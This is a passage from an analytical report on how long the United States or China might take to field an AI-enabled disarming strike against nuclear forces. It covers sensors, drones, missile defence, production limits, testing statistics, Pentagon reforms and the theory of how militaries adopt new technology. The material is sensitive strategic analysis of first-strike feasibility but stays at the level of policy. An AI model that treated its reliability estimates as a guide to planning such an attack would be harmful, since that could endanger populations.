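An attacker would need other sensors besides these satellites, because their radar detects movement and would lose a launcher parked under a bridge until it drove off again. SDA has planned a system close to what the attacker would need, a Custody Layer of satellites meant to find and track targets that may soon move. It set up the program in May 2025, but by early 2026 the program still had no funding, and officials could not say when or how it would proceed.

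Tracking aircraft from space could help an attacker find bombers and airborne command posts. In 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion agreement for such tracking, and Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* projects a first constellation by 2028. The Space Force later announced another $615 million for three other companies, partly to avoid depending on a single technical solution, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards*. If the Space Force meets the 2028 date, it will have an early version about two years after the SpaceX award, but SDA's record suggests adding at least a year.

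None of these satellites is meant to find submarine wakes, as the satellites in Pimpale's proposal would. A wake-detection program would have to start near the beginning of the acquisition process, even if AI supplied the detection method tomorrow.

#### Undersea sensors and drones

The Explorer-class ships are late because their design is not finished. They have twin hulls, so small changes in weight alter how they sit in the water. The contract requires the full functional design, which covers the structure and the routes for power and water, before construction starts, but only about 20 percent of it was complete by January 2026. The shipyard will also need over 50 percent more workers by 2028. The five existing surveillance ships are nearing the end of their service lives, so at first the new ships will mostly replace lost capacity.

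Orca, a drone about the size of a railroad car, shows how far the Navy is from having a large fleet of underwater drones. The Navy began developing it in fiscal 2017 to lay mines. Boeing had trouble getting materials and building the pressure vessels, which protect equipment from the weight of the water at depth. The *AI 2027* scenario envisions a few thousand underwater drones, but the Navy will have received six Orcas in about ten years, including one for testing, if the remaining deliveries arrive on time.

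Thousands of smaller drones might be easier to build than a few Orcas, but they would probably lack the endurance to follow a submarine for weeks. The Navy has a newer project to buy undersea drones that companies already sell, but as of January 2026 it was still writing the requirements. In September 2025 the Secretary of the Navy had also paused all new decisions and contracts for robotic systems while officials worked on a plan to reorganize them. Much of the Navy's work on submarine detection is secret, so public schedules are a weaker guide here than they are for ships.

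#### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, a missile shield for the United States, in January 2025. Its most ambitious part is a large fleet of orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines are burning. Because the interceptors circle the Earth, only a small share would be near a rival's launch sites at any moment, so the United States would have to buy many interceptors for each missile it wanted to stop.

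Trump wants the Golden Dome missile shield to be working by 2028, but the government has released little to show how. After Congress provided a first $23 billion, lawmakers asked for a deployment schedule, performance measures and a final design. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don’t know how it will be spent* (2026) reported that six months later they had received none of these. In April, Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) reported that the official price had risen from $175 billion to $185 billion, and that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, had told Congress he would not produce the orbital interceptors unless they proved affordable and scalable.

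In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for lawmakers, put the price of Golden Dome at $1.2 trillion over 20 years (The Washington Times, 2026). Orbital interceptors account for about 70 percent of that, or roughly $840 billion, and are the largest source of disagreement with the Pentagon, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. The Pentagon's awards in April 2026 totaled $3.2 billion. Guetlein replied that CBO had used outdated costs for existing technology and had not reflected current plans. But the program's defenders declined to explain their disagreement in detail, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026).

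CBO also found that the $1.2 trillion system could not fully stop an all-out attack. But a shield that had to stop only the missiles left after a disarming strike could be much smaller, so an attacker could use a partly built Golden Dome well before it became the shield that Trump has promised. Still, the general has not decided whether to produce the interceptors, so many are unlikely to be in orbit by 2028.

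### Factories, launches, workers and parts

Rockets limit the size of a satellite force less than they used to. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in December 2026 that the United States was putting more than 200 satellites into orbit in three months, compared with roughly 400 in the past decade, Greenwood reported. If that pace of about 800 a year holds and each satellite lasts five years, the network would level off at about 4,000, because every later launch would replace a worn-out satellite. Pimpale's plan calls for tens of thousands of interceptors. SpaceX launches its own Starlink communications satellites faster than 800 a year, so a determined government could probably find more rockets, but it would still have to build thousands of interceptors every year to maintain the shield.

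Shortages of small parts can delay an entire satellite constellation. SDA blamed part of its delay on a shortage of the laser terminals that let satellites exchange data, and the missile-tracking program in higher orbits had trouble getting circuit boards assembled. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that some electronic parts for its motors come from only two or three suppliers worldwide, often none of them American. It also competes for engines with the builders of AI data centers, who buy the same Caterpillar models to run generators, so the AI boom is slowing the production of military hardware.

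For drones, many of the missing parts are Chinese. Steckler reports that Chinese companies hold 90 percent of the American commercial drone market and over 80 percent of the world market. American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China may soon dominate the older kinds of computer chips that control motors, radios and sensors. US rules limit Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building the components in the United States costs "literally 100 times more." American labor is also expensive. One Ukrainian drone and electronics maker pays its average worker about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

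Steckler's finding about autonomous drones applies only partly here. Nuclear submarines and spy satellites use chips and rare earths, but they do not depend on parts from consumer drones. Dependence on those parts could be a serious problem for an attacker that wanted drone swarms, whether under water or inside the rival's territory. If that rival were China, it could delay American fielding of the swarms by refusing to sell the parts.

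Skilled labor may be the hardest shortage to fix with money. The Navy last did major design work on an attack submarine about 25 years ago, and officials told GAO that they struggle to keep engineers with the necessary skills. The Navy is spending billions on suppliers and shipyard wages, yet the Virginia program is already behind its own recovery plan. The programs in the table are late even though Congress gave the military about $1 trillion for 2026, the most on record.

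### What the reforms since November 2025 have changed

In November 2025 the Pentagon issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, and Congress passed related reforms soon afterward. Portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related weapons, replaced the offices that had divided those responsibilities. The Pentagon also abolished its formal process for approving requirements, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which had a reputation for being slow. The new rules favor commercial products and let officials match the amount of testing to the size and type of a program.

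Under the strategy, officials are to explore a faster way to buy complete kill chains, meaning everything from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that hits it. The Pentagon has no fully funded way to build, test and deliver a kill chain from commercial products within 24 months of a request, according to the strategy. A disarming capability would consist of several kill chains, though few of its parts are sold commercially.

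The average delivery time that major programs expect rose over the past year to just over 12 years. This is weak evidence against the reforms, because GAO collected much of its information by January 2026 and most of the programs began long before the reforms. The aircraft-tracking satellites are a better test, since one of the new portfolio offices is buying them, but nobody will know the result until 2028.

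Earlier reforms give reason for doubt. Steckler quotes an Army history which found that attempts to fix acquisition between 1960 and 2009 had led to "only minor improvements." The Pentagon has also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce since 2025, just as the new executives took on work that several offices used to share. Central control does not guarantee speed either. The F-35 fighter has had a single program office since 2001, but it ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over its original cost.

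An earlier attempt to speed up buying ran into trouble when programs started with immature technology. Since 2018, the Pentagon has used a set of rules called the middle tier of acquisition, which lets programs skip many of the usual steps and aim to finish within five years. Of the 40 large programs that had taken this route by 2025, 18 started with technology that was not ready. Eight of those 18 are still on this route, and seven of the eight have technology that needs more work before troops can use it. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

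The fastest recent case also relied on a proven design. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract came through a program that dates from 2022, so this speed was not a result of the new reforms.

The Pentagon can buy a system quickly when someone has already made it work. A disarming capability that depended on a recent AI breakthrough would, almost by definition, need hardware that nobody had built. AI might help show sooner that new designs work, and war might make leaders accept cruder ones, but current reforms do neither.

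### China

A country other than the United States could field such a force first. China publishes nothing like GAO's audits, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable average, and a Chinese program usually becomes visible only after years of work. This makes it hard to check claims that China buys weapons several times faster than the United States.

The evidence about factories is better. China produces over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, along with the batteries and minerals they need, so it would not face the shortage of parts that Steckler describes. This gives it an advantage in drones and probably in other mass-produced hardware. It is much weaker evidence of an advantage in quiet submarines or orbital interceptors, which require skills that making drones does not develop.

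China seems to be working on weapons in orbit. Greenwood reported that in late October 2026 China fired a missile from the ground and apparently tried to shoot it down with a weapon on one of its satellites. The weapon had been in orbit for several months, and it is unclear whether it hit anything. Meink called China's progress rapid. But one test is far from a working shield, and the United States does not have an orbital shield either.

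Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had tried to disguise the test by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time. If other governments learn of a program only when its first weapon fires in orbit, they cannot tell how long it took to build, and they may have lost years of warning.

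## Testing a strike that cannot be rehearsed

Once builders deliver a weapon, the military still has to find out whether it works and how reliably, a process called test and evaluation. American programs begin with developmental testing, in which engineers check the design against its specifications and fix what fails. Ordinary troops then use the system in operational testing, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Steckler notes that US law requires operational testing, and cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of the cost of developing a fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for a guided weapon.

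The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees the trials for the Pentagon. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the trials commonly expose immature software, poor reliability, weak network connections and vulnerability to cyberattack. Finding and fixing such faults can take years. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. THAAD, a ground-based missile defense system, began testing in 1995 and reached its first unit in 2008. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the early test failures, so a better design would have avoided much of that delay.

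Software goes through the same process. The Air Force has tested a new version of its cloud-based air defense command system every quarter since June 2023, with operational testers observing from the start. The formal operational assessment still took place about a year late, in September 2025, because the software was not ready.

### Directive 3000.09 and learned systems

Weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator face an additional review under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The current version of the directive dates from January 2023 and created a working group to support those reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*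 (2023).

The review would probably add little to the time needed to field a disarming capability. The Pentagon can waive it, and U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* covers only how the defense secretary must report a waiver. Software that finds launchers and passes their positions to human planners may not count as an autonomous weapon. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should expand to cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets.

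A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with the concern that a rapid update could leave less time for testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft would require DOT&E to check that these systems work against "adaptive adversaries." It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from picking targets for one.

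Learned systems are hard to certify mainly because adversaries adapt. Engineers write ordinary software as explicit rules, which testers can inspect. A learned system gets its behavior from examples, so testers mostly have to measure how well it does on further examples. The results hold only for situations similar to those tested, and an enemy will look for different ones. Steckler writes that US Marines once fooled a security camera that relied on AI by posing as trees and concealing themselves in cardboard boxes. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable decoys and cloaks that mask body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

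Developers can retrain the system once they know about a trick, but retraining may make it worse at something else. Researchers on self-driving cars call this a "seesaw effect". Cars trained on crash data swerved so hard to avoid collisions that they crashed more. Developers therefore have to repeat at least some of the old tests on each retrained version. A missile crew with a good disguise may also save it for a war, leaving the attacker no examples to train or test on.

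### How many trials would prove the strike

A military can test most parts of a disarming strike separately, by firing missiles on a range, tracking its own submarines and running its software on old satellite images. But it cannot test the whole strike on the real target without starting a war.

Suppose that a rival has 200 targets, that the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, and that success against one has no effect on the others. The chance that none survives is *p* multiplied by itself 200 times. For a 90 percent chance of complete success,

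*p*²⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *p* ≈ 0.9995.

The attacker can afford to fail against only about one target in 1,900. To show that its forces are this reliable, it needs a run of successes so long that less reliable forces would be unlikely to produce it. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the number of trials *n*, all successful, must satisfy

*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p* ≈ 5,700.

If no trial fails, the requirement is 5,700 trials, which would take more than fifteen years at one a day. A single failure raises it to about 9,000. The requirement is proportional to the number of targets, at about 28 trials each if none fail, so if a rival doubles its launchers, its enemy needs twice as many trials.

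Much depends on what outcome the leaders would accept, so the table changes the definition of success while keeping the 200 targets and the 90 percent chance of success.

| Result the leaders want | Needed chance of destroying each target | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No target survives | 99.95 percent | About 5,700 |
| At most one survives | 99.7 percent | About 1,100 |
| At most 20 survive | 92 percent | About 37 |

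A government that favored damage limitation and had some missile defenses might settle for the standard in the last row, and a few dozen trials need not take years. The argument that testing would delay a disarming strike is therefore much stronger for leaders who insist on complete success.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real ones would probably cluster. A disguise that hides one launcher from the software may hide fifty, and a failed satellite affects every target below it. Clustering slightly improves the odds that no target survives, because when failures occur together, more strikes have none. But it makes the last row far too optimistic, since one shared mistake could leave many more than 20 targets intact. It also makes trials less informative, because testers would learn little more from a thousand tests against the same decoy on the same clear day than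 from one.

Firing two weapons at each target greatly reduces the testing needed. If the two succeed or fail independently, each has to work only about 97.7 percent of the time, which testers could show with about 130 successful trials. The second weapon solves the problem of unreliable missiles but doesn't help if the target's position is wrong, because both weapons would hit the same empty patch of forest.

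Testing the parts separately does not reduce the number of trials needed either. If the attacker must find, follow and hit each target, the testers need about 5,700 trials of each step without a failure. Some of these trials are easy to run, especially those that run software on stored images. But separate tests miss failures between the steps, such as a correct position that reaches the missile crew too late.

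### Pooled data, tracking exercises and simulation

DOT&E recommends that testers design trials statistically and combine data from separate events to learn as much as possible from scarce tests. If 4,000 earlier firings of a missile count as fair evidence, 1,700 more would be enough. Old data are most useful for mature hardware, such as a missile that crews have fired for decades, and less useful for a new AI model, because the earlier results came from different software.

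Tracking exercises could quickly supply many trials, with the rival's real forces as targets. An attacker that tried to locate all 200 targets every day would make 5,700 attempts in about a month. But it would have trouble scoring the results, because a launcher that the sensors never saw does not appear in the records as a failure, and the attacker may not know exactly how many launchers exist. Attempts on consecutive days also involve the same vehicles, crews and hiding places, so they are far from independent. In a crisis the rival would probably send more of its forces out of their bases and change how they move.

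The attacker knows where its own submarines are, so it can score exercises against them, but a rival's submarines sound and behave differently. DOT&E reports that the US Navy still needs a mobile target that can accurately represent a diesel-electric submarine, and copies of the countermeasures that enemy submarines would launch against torpedoes. The Navy is considering using submarines it is about to retire as moving targets that torpedoes could hit, but it has few of these and could not reuse one after sinking it.

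Simulation fills many of these gaps, and AI may make it much cheaper to build and run. DOT&E considers it necessary because live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible." But testers have to compare a simulation's predictions with physical trials before they can trust it, and DOT&E wants them to keep making those comparisons. Rivals now develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programs. In fiscal 2024, the Pentagon also stopped funding a simulation of its whole missile defense system.

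A million simulated strikes would remove nearly all the uncertainty due to chance, but they would not correct a mistake in the model, such as omitting a tunnel the attacker does not know about, because every run would contain the same mistake. A handful of live trials might not reveal the mistake either. If the simulated failure rate were one in 1,900 and the real one were one in 50, thirty live trials would still have a better than even chance of all succeeding. A weapon may get far fewer physical tests than that. The Navy used a rocket sled to drive a new Tomahawk warhead into targets in fiscal 2021 and 2024, then postponed a third test because it lacked the hardware.

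A cyber operation against nuclear command and control might otherwise be a quick way to weaken a rival's response, but it is especially hard to test. The attackers can practice on a copy of the network, which they have to build from whatever their spies have learned. DOT&E says the United States needs to invest more in realistic copies of target networks even for its ordinary cyber tests. If the copy lacks a backup radio or runs an older version of the software, even thousands of successful rehearsals are weak evidence that the attack would work. Trying the code on the real network would be more informative, but the rival might notice and fix the vulnerability.

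### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which contains the order, described some of the office's work as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory." DOT&E was back up to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By then the naval team had gone from 15 posts to 8, and the team for space and strategic weapons from 14 to 9. These teams cover much of the hardware that a disarming strike would need.

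DOT&E oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or ended. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the fast-track middle tier of acquisition. Staff told GAO that they now had to cover fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) named electronic warfare as one of them. Staff also said they had lost access to test data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented flaws, but Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) pointed out that GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened.

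Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The next budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. DOT&E also removed its public annual reports from its website in the summer of 2026. The Pentagon said this was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still online, though no longer linked, and posted copies. Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democrats on the armed services committees, asked Hegseth in August to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They added that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December for better testing policies.

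The cuts probably shorten fielding time less than one would expect from the staff numbers. DOT&E approves test plans and judges results, but the military services run most of the tests and still need the same ranges, targets and instruments. For example, the Missile Defense Agency depends on two aging ships to collect flight-test data, and it does not expect their replacements to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

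### Leaders who skip the tests

A government in a hurry could skip most of the tests. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." This works for cheap drones because the army can use the next version a few weeks later. The United States also fielded its Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, but the initial tests had been too limited to prepare them for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, where they performed poorly.

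An attacker gets only one attempt at a disarming strike. Suppose it stops testing after 59 trials without a failure. Those trials would show, with 95 percent confidence, that its forces would destroy each target at least 95 percent of the time. If the true figure were 95 percent, ten of the 200 targets would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about one in 28,000. The forces might be much more reliable than that, but the attacker's leaders would have no good way to know.

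Most leaders would probably hesitate to order a strike that could not be rehearsed. Nikita Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and to consider whether he would believe it. Doubt would restrain a leader less in a crisis. A leader convinced that the rival was about to launch would weigh a risky strike against the full force of the rival's attack, and might strike even with a poor chance of success. Advisers could also mistake good results in simulation for proof that the strike would work.

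Skipping tests can take years off the fielding time, but it leaves the attacker with an unproven force. This does not make the rival much safer, because it cannot see the test records and has to plan for the possibility that the force works. The need for testing delays only attackers whose leaders insist on proof, whereas a shortage of interceptors delays any attacker that needs them, even one with reckless leaders.

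## Integration, training and doctrine

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. A defense official described this to Steckler, who attributes it to a lack of doctrine and training. A delivered system makes a force more capable only when its data reaches the people who need it, commanders trust its output and crews know how to use it. Someone also has to rewrite the plans and the rules on who may give which orders.

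Slow handling of data could ruin a disarming strike. Suppose a satellite spots a mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour. The position has to pass from the agency that operates the satellite to analysts, then to planners, then to a submarine crew, whose missile flies for ten minutes. If the handoffs take five minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometers when the warhead arrives, an area of about 310 square kilometers. If they take an hour, the area is about 6,800 square kilometers, roughly 22 times as large, even though the satellite and missile are the same. Roads would limit where the launcher could go, and new sightings might correct the aim.

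### Adoption-capacity theory and the aircraft carrier

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some militaries adopt major innovations and others fail to. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the theory to AI. In this theory, who adopts an innovation, and how fast, depends on its cost and the organizational change it requires. Cost depends partly on the unit price and on whether civilian companies already make the underlying technology. Organizational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a military sees as its central task or threatens the standing of an elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

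Rich militaries have an advantage in adopting innovations that are expensive but don't require them to reorganize. Even they can fail to adopt innovations that require a lot of organizational change. Leading militaries often struggle with such innovations because it is hard to argue for upheaval in a force that already considers itself the best.

Horowitz's main example is carrier aviation. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was committed to battleships and valued carriers mostly for planes that could spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that attacked on its own. Japan demonstrated this at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, 23 years after the invention. Copying the idea was difficult even after everyone understood it. The Soviet Union tried for decades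 and failed. In 2018, after two decades of work, China's navy was only starting to become competent at it.

The case fits the theory, but it does not show how much of the 23 years was organizational delay. The aircraft of 1918 could do little harm to a battleship, so some of that time went into building better planes. The British also eventually learned to use carriers effectively, and their carrier aircraft put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto in 1940. The carrier is better evidence that a state can fall behind even when it invented the weapon or has plenty of money for it.

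The theory suggests that some parts of a disarming capability would be much easier to adopt than others. Software that finds launchers in satellite images does not threaten senior officers, and Horowitz expects little resistance to such tools, which include the Pentagon's Project Maven. Underwater drones could meet far more resistance, because following enemy submarines is a prized task of crewed attack submarines. Officers who made their careers in those submarines might accept drones only as scouts, much as British admirals accepted aircraft carriers. The strike itself would require little new thinking, at least in the United States, where planners have prepared attacks on enemy nuclear forces since early in the Cold War.

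### Ding on the spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, quoted in the Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he wrote that without diffusion "even the most extraordinary advances will not matter."

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) uses electricity to examine how armed forces adopt a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefit only when other technologies change to suit it. The paper puts AI in the same category. Engineers built the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses kept growing until the Second. Armed forces adopted it at different times for fleet radios, searchlights,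 submarine propulsion and aiming guns, so the whole process took many decades.

They also argue that militaries backed by a strong civilian industry gain the most. In 1904 Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak to support the rest of the change. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

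Ding and Dafoe distinguish this slow transformation from the adoption of narrower technologies, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. A disarming capability is probably one of the narrower technologies, because it is a particular set of weapons and sensors with one purpose. A state could have it long before AI had changed how its infantry fights or its depots order spare parts. The Russian case suggests this too, since a backward military fielded one advanced electronic technique before anyone else did. Ding's argument still applies to building the hardware, because a state with few engineers and weak suppliers would struggle to produce thousands of satellites or drones.

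### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler's Carnegie study of August 2026 builds on Horowitz and Ding and is the most detailed recent account of what slows the American military's adoption of AI. The study is qualitative, based on Steckler's Army service and his interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. He studied a single case, autonomous drones, which navigate and make decisions without human control, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups.

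| Barrier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Making the system work in combat at all | The best object-recognition models that run on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance from people and units | The Army tried to fit drones into the habits of helicopter crews |
| Bureaucratic processes | Procedures for buying and approving | Responsibility for one attack drone was split between an office for the aircraft and an office for the munition |
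| Political obstacles | Congress, companies, voters and activists | Both parties lobbied to keep a troubled class of warship in production to protect jobs |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, workers, parts and money | American drone makers depend on Chinese parts |
| Testing and evaluation | Proving that the system is safe and reliable | Human evaluators limit the pace as much as technical progress does |
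| Integration complexities | Fitting the system into units and training people to trust it | New drones arrived without guidance on how to use them |
| Oversight constraints | Human approval of missions and strikes | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for clearance to fire |

The study does not measure how many months each barrier adds, and the barriers overlap, so adding them up would not give a fielding time. Steckler chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. He expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and spread, though they would still face distrust and integration problems.

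The Replicator Initiative ran into several of the barriers at once. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. The program had no budget of its own, so it depended on the services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and nobody wrote new doctrine for using them.

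#### Two decades of helicopters and drones

Steckler's longest example begins in Iraq in 2006, when Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The colonel who commanded the aviation brigade involved said the mission success rate rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. He was describing his own unit, but pilots were impressed too. The task force kept experimenting, constantly upgraded its equipment, and assigned drones according to each mission's needs.

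The Army did not adopt this way of working more widely. From 2014 it put Shadow drones, which infantry brigades had used for reconnaissance, into Apache squadrons, mainly to fill a gap left by a scout helicopter it was retiring. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache handled easily. Busy Apache crews had little attention to spare for a drone poorly connected to their cockpit. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone but aviation units considered it "just a liability."

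Some units left their Shadow drones at home when they went to war. But officers had few ways to report that pairing the drones with Apache helicopters was failing, and the Army rewarded those who persisted. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program, the Army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing. The effort lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

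A drone designed for the job might have kept up with the Apache, but better engineering would not have helped the Army notice that its plan was failing. A military preparing a disarming strike would have the same problem, with more dangerous consequences, if crews reported success because their superiors wanted to hear it.

#### Why drones in Ukraine still have pilots

Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year, and both have a strong reason to do without pilots, because the enemy can jam their radio links. Yet Steckler found that all of these systems still need at least one human operator. Current models can recognize a tank fairly easily, but have more trouble telling a working tank from a wrecked one, or a friendly soldier from an enemy, through smoke and rain. A small drone cannot carry the computers, sensors and batteries that the better models need. Satellite images help high-flying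 aircraft navigate without GPS, but no comparable collection of images exists for drones that fly just above the ground.

Armies have therefore automated only part of the flight. On many drones, the pilot selects a target and software steers the last stretch, even if the link to the pilot fails. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Other units avoid jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fiber-optic cable. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

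These technical limits are the part of the study most likely to go out of date. Many of them come from the small size of the drones. A spy satellite, by contrast, can send its images to a data center with as much computing power as a government will pay for. Underwater drones can be large enough to carry good computers, but seawater blocks most radio signals, so a drone following a submarine would have to make many decisions on its own.

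More complex equipment takes longer to learn. Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions. Ukraine took more than a year to bring the F-16 into regular use, even though the aircraft was mature and the country was fighting for survival. The United States agreed to send the fighters in May 2023, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

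### Linking sensors and weapons across the services

A disarming strike would need some form of the network that the Pentagon calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. The plan is to connect selected American forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that commanders can share data and act on it faster. Auditors and former officials disagree about how well it is going.

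GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that after six years the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. GAO warned that this would probably deliver the capability much more slowly, "if at all." It recommended that the Pentagon create a common framework to guide spending and measure progress, set up a way to share lessons, and work on the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with two of these recommendations and partly with the other.

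Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe CJADC2 as a success. They say it reached a "minimum viable capability," a first version good enough to use, in 18 months, and that the Pentagon deployed it worldwide six months later. Soldiers worked directly with engineers, and the program changed working methods along with the software. Radha Plumb used to head the office that ran the program, so she has an interest in its reputation. But Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, had already reported the first version in February 2024.

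Both accounts can be right because they cover different work. Plumb and Horowitz are describing software for operations centers, where a limited number of staff officers combine data and make decisions. GAO looked at the larger project of connecting the services' own sensors, radios and weapons. Services that work in isolation tend to build systems with different data formats. If 40 systems each use their own format and every pair has to communicate, engineers need up to 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 translations, compared with 40 connections if all the systems use one standard.

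The Army's network is an example of how long new systems take to reach ordinary units. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined two efforts, a short-term fix and a longer-term system called Next Generation Command and Control. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army wants the full system in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but has not decided which units will receive it each year or estimated the total cost. *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that recent exercises had brought the Army and its foreign partners closer to seeing all their data on a single screen.

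A disarming strike would need integration on a scale between these two projects. Its planners would work in a few operations centers and would need fast links to particular submarines, missile units and satellites, but not to 11 Army divisions.

China might find it easier to integrate military AI. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the Chinese state can set technical standards for civilian and military AI directly, while Western standards are negotiated among many parties. Ruzic infers this from exercises and published doctrine, because China's internal processes are closed to outsiders. But Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China is far from a scientific superpower judged by how well it spreads technology. A government may be good at imposing a data format but bad at getting thousands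 of organizations to use new tools well.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots in all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have powers like those of a military service and would combine procurement with operations, so that units and engineers could adapt equipment together. Hegseth also announced new job specialties to give drone operators a career path. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service would set up its own component under the command.

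The plan addresses several of Steckler's barriers, including careers that reward old ways of fighting and the split between those who buy equipment and those who use it. The schedule is short. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that calls for initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. The officials in charge want to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president a choice of commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the officials wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

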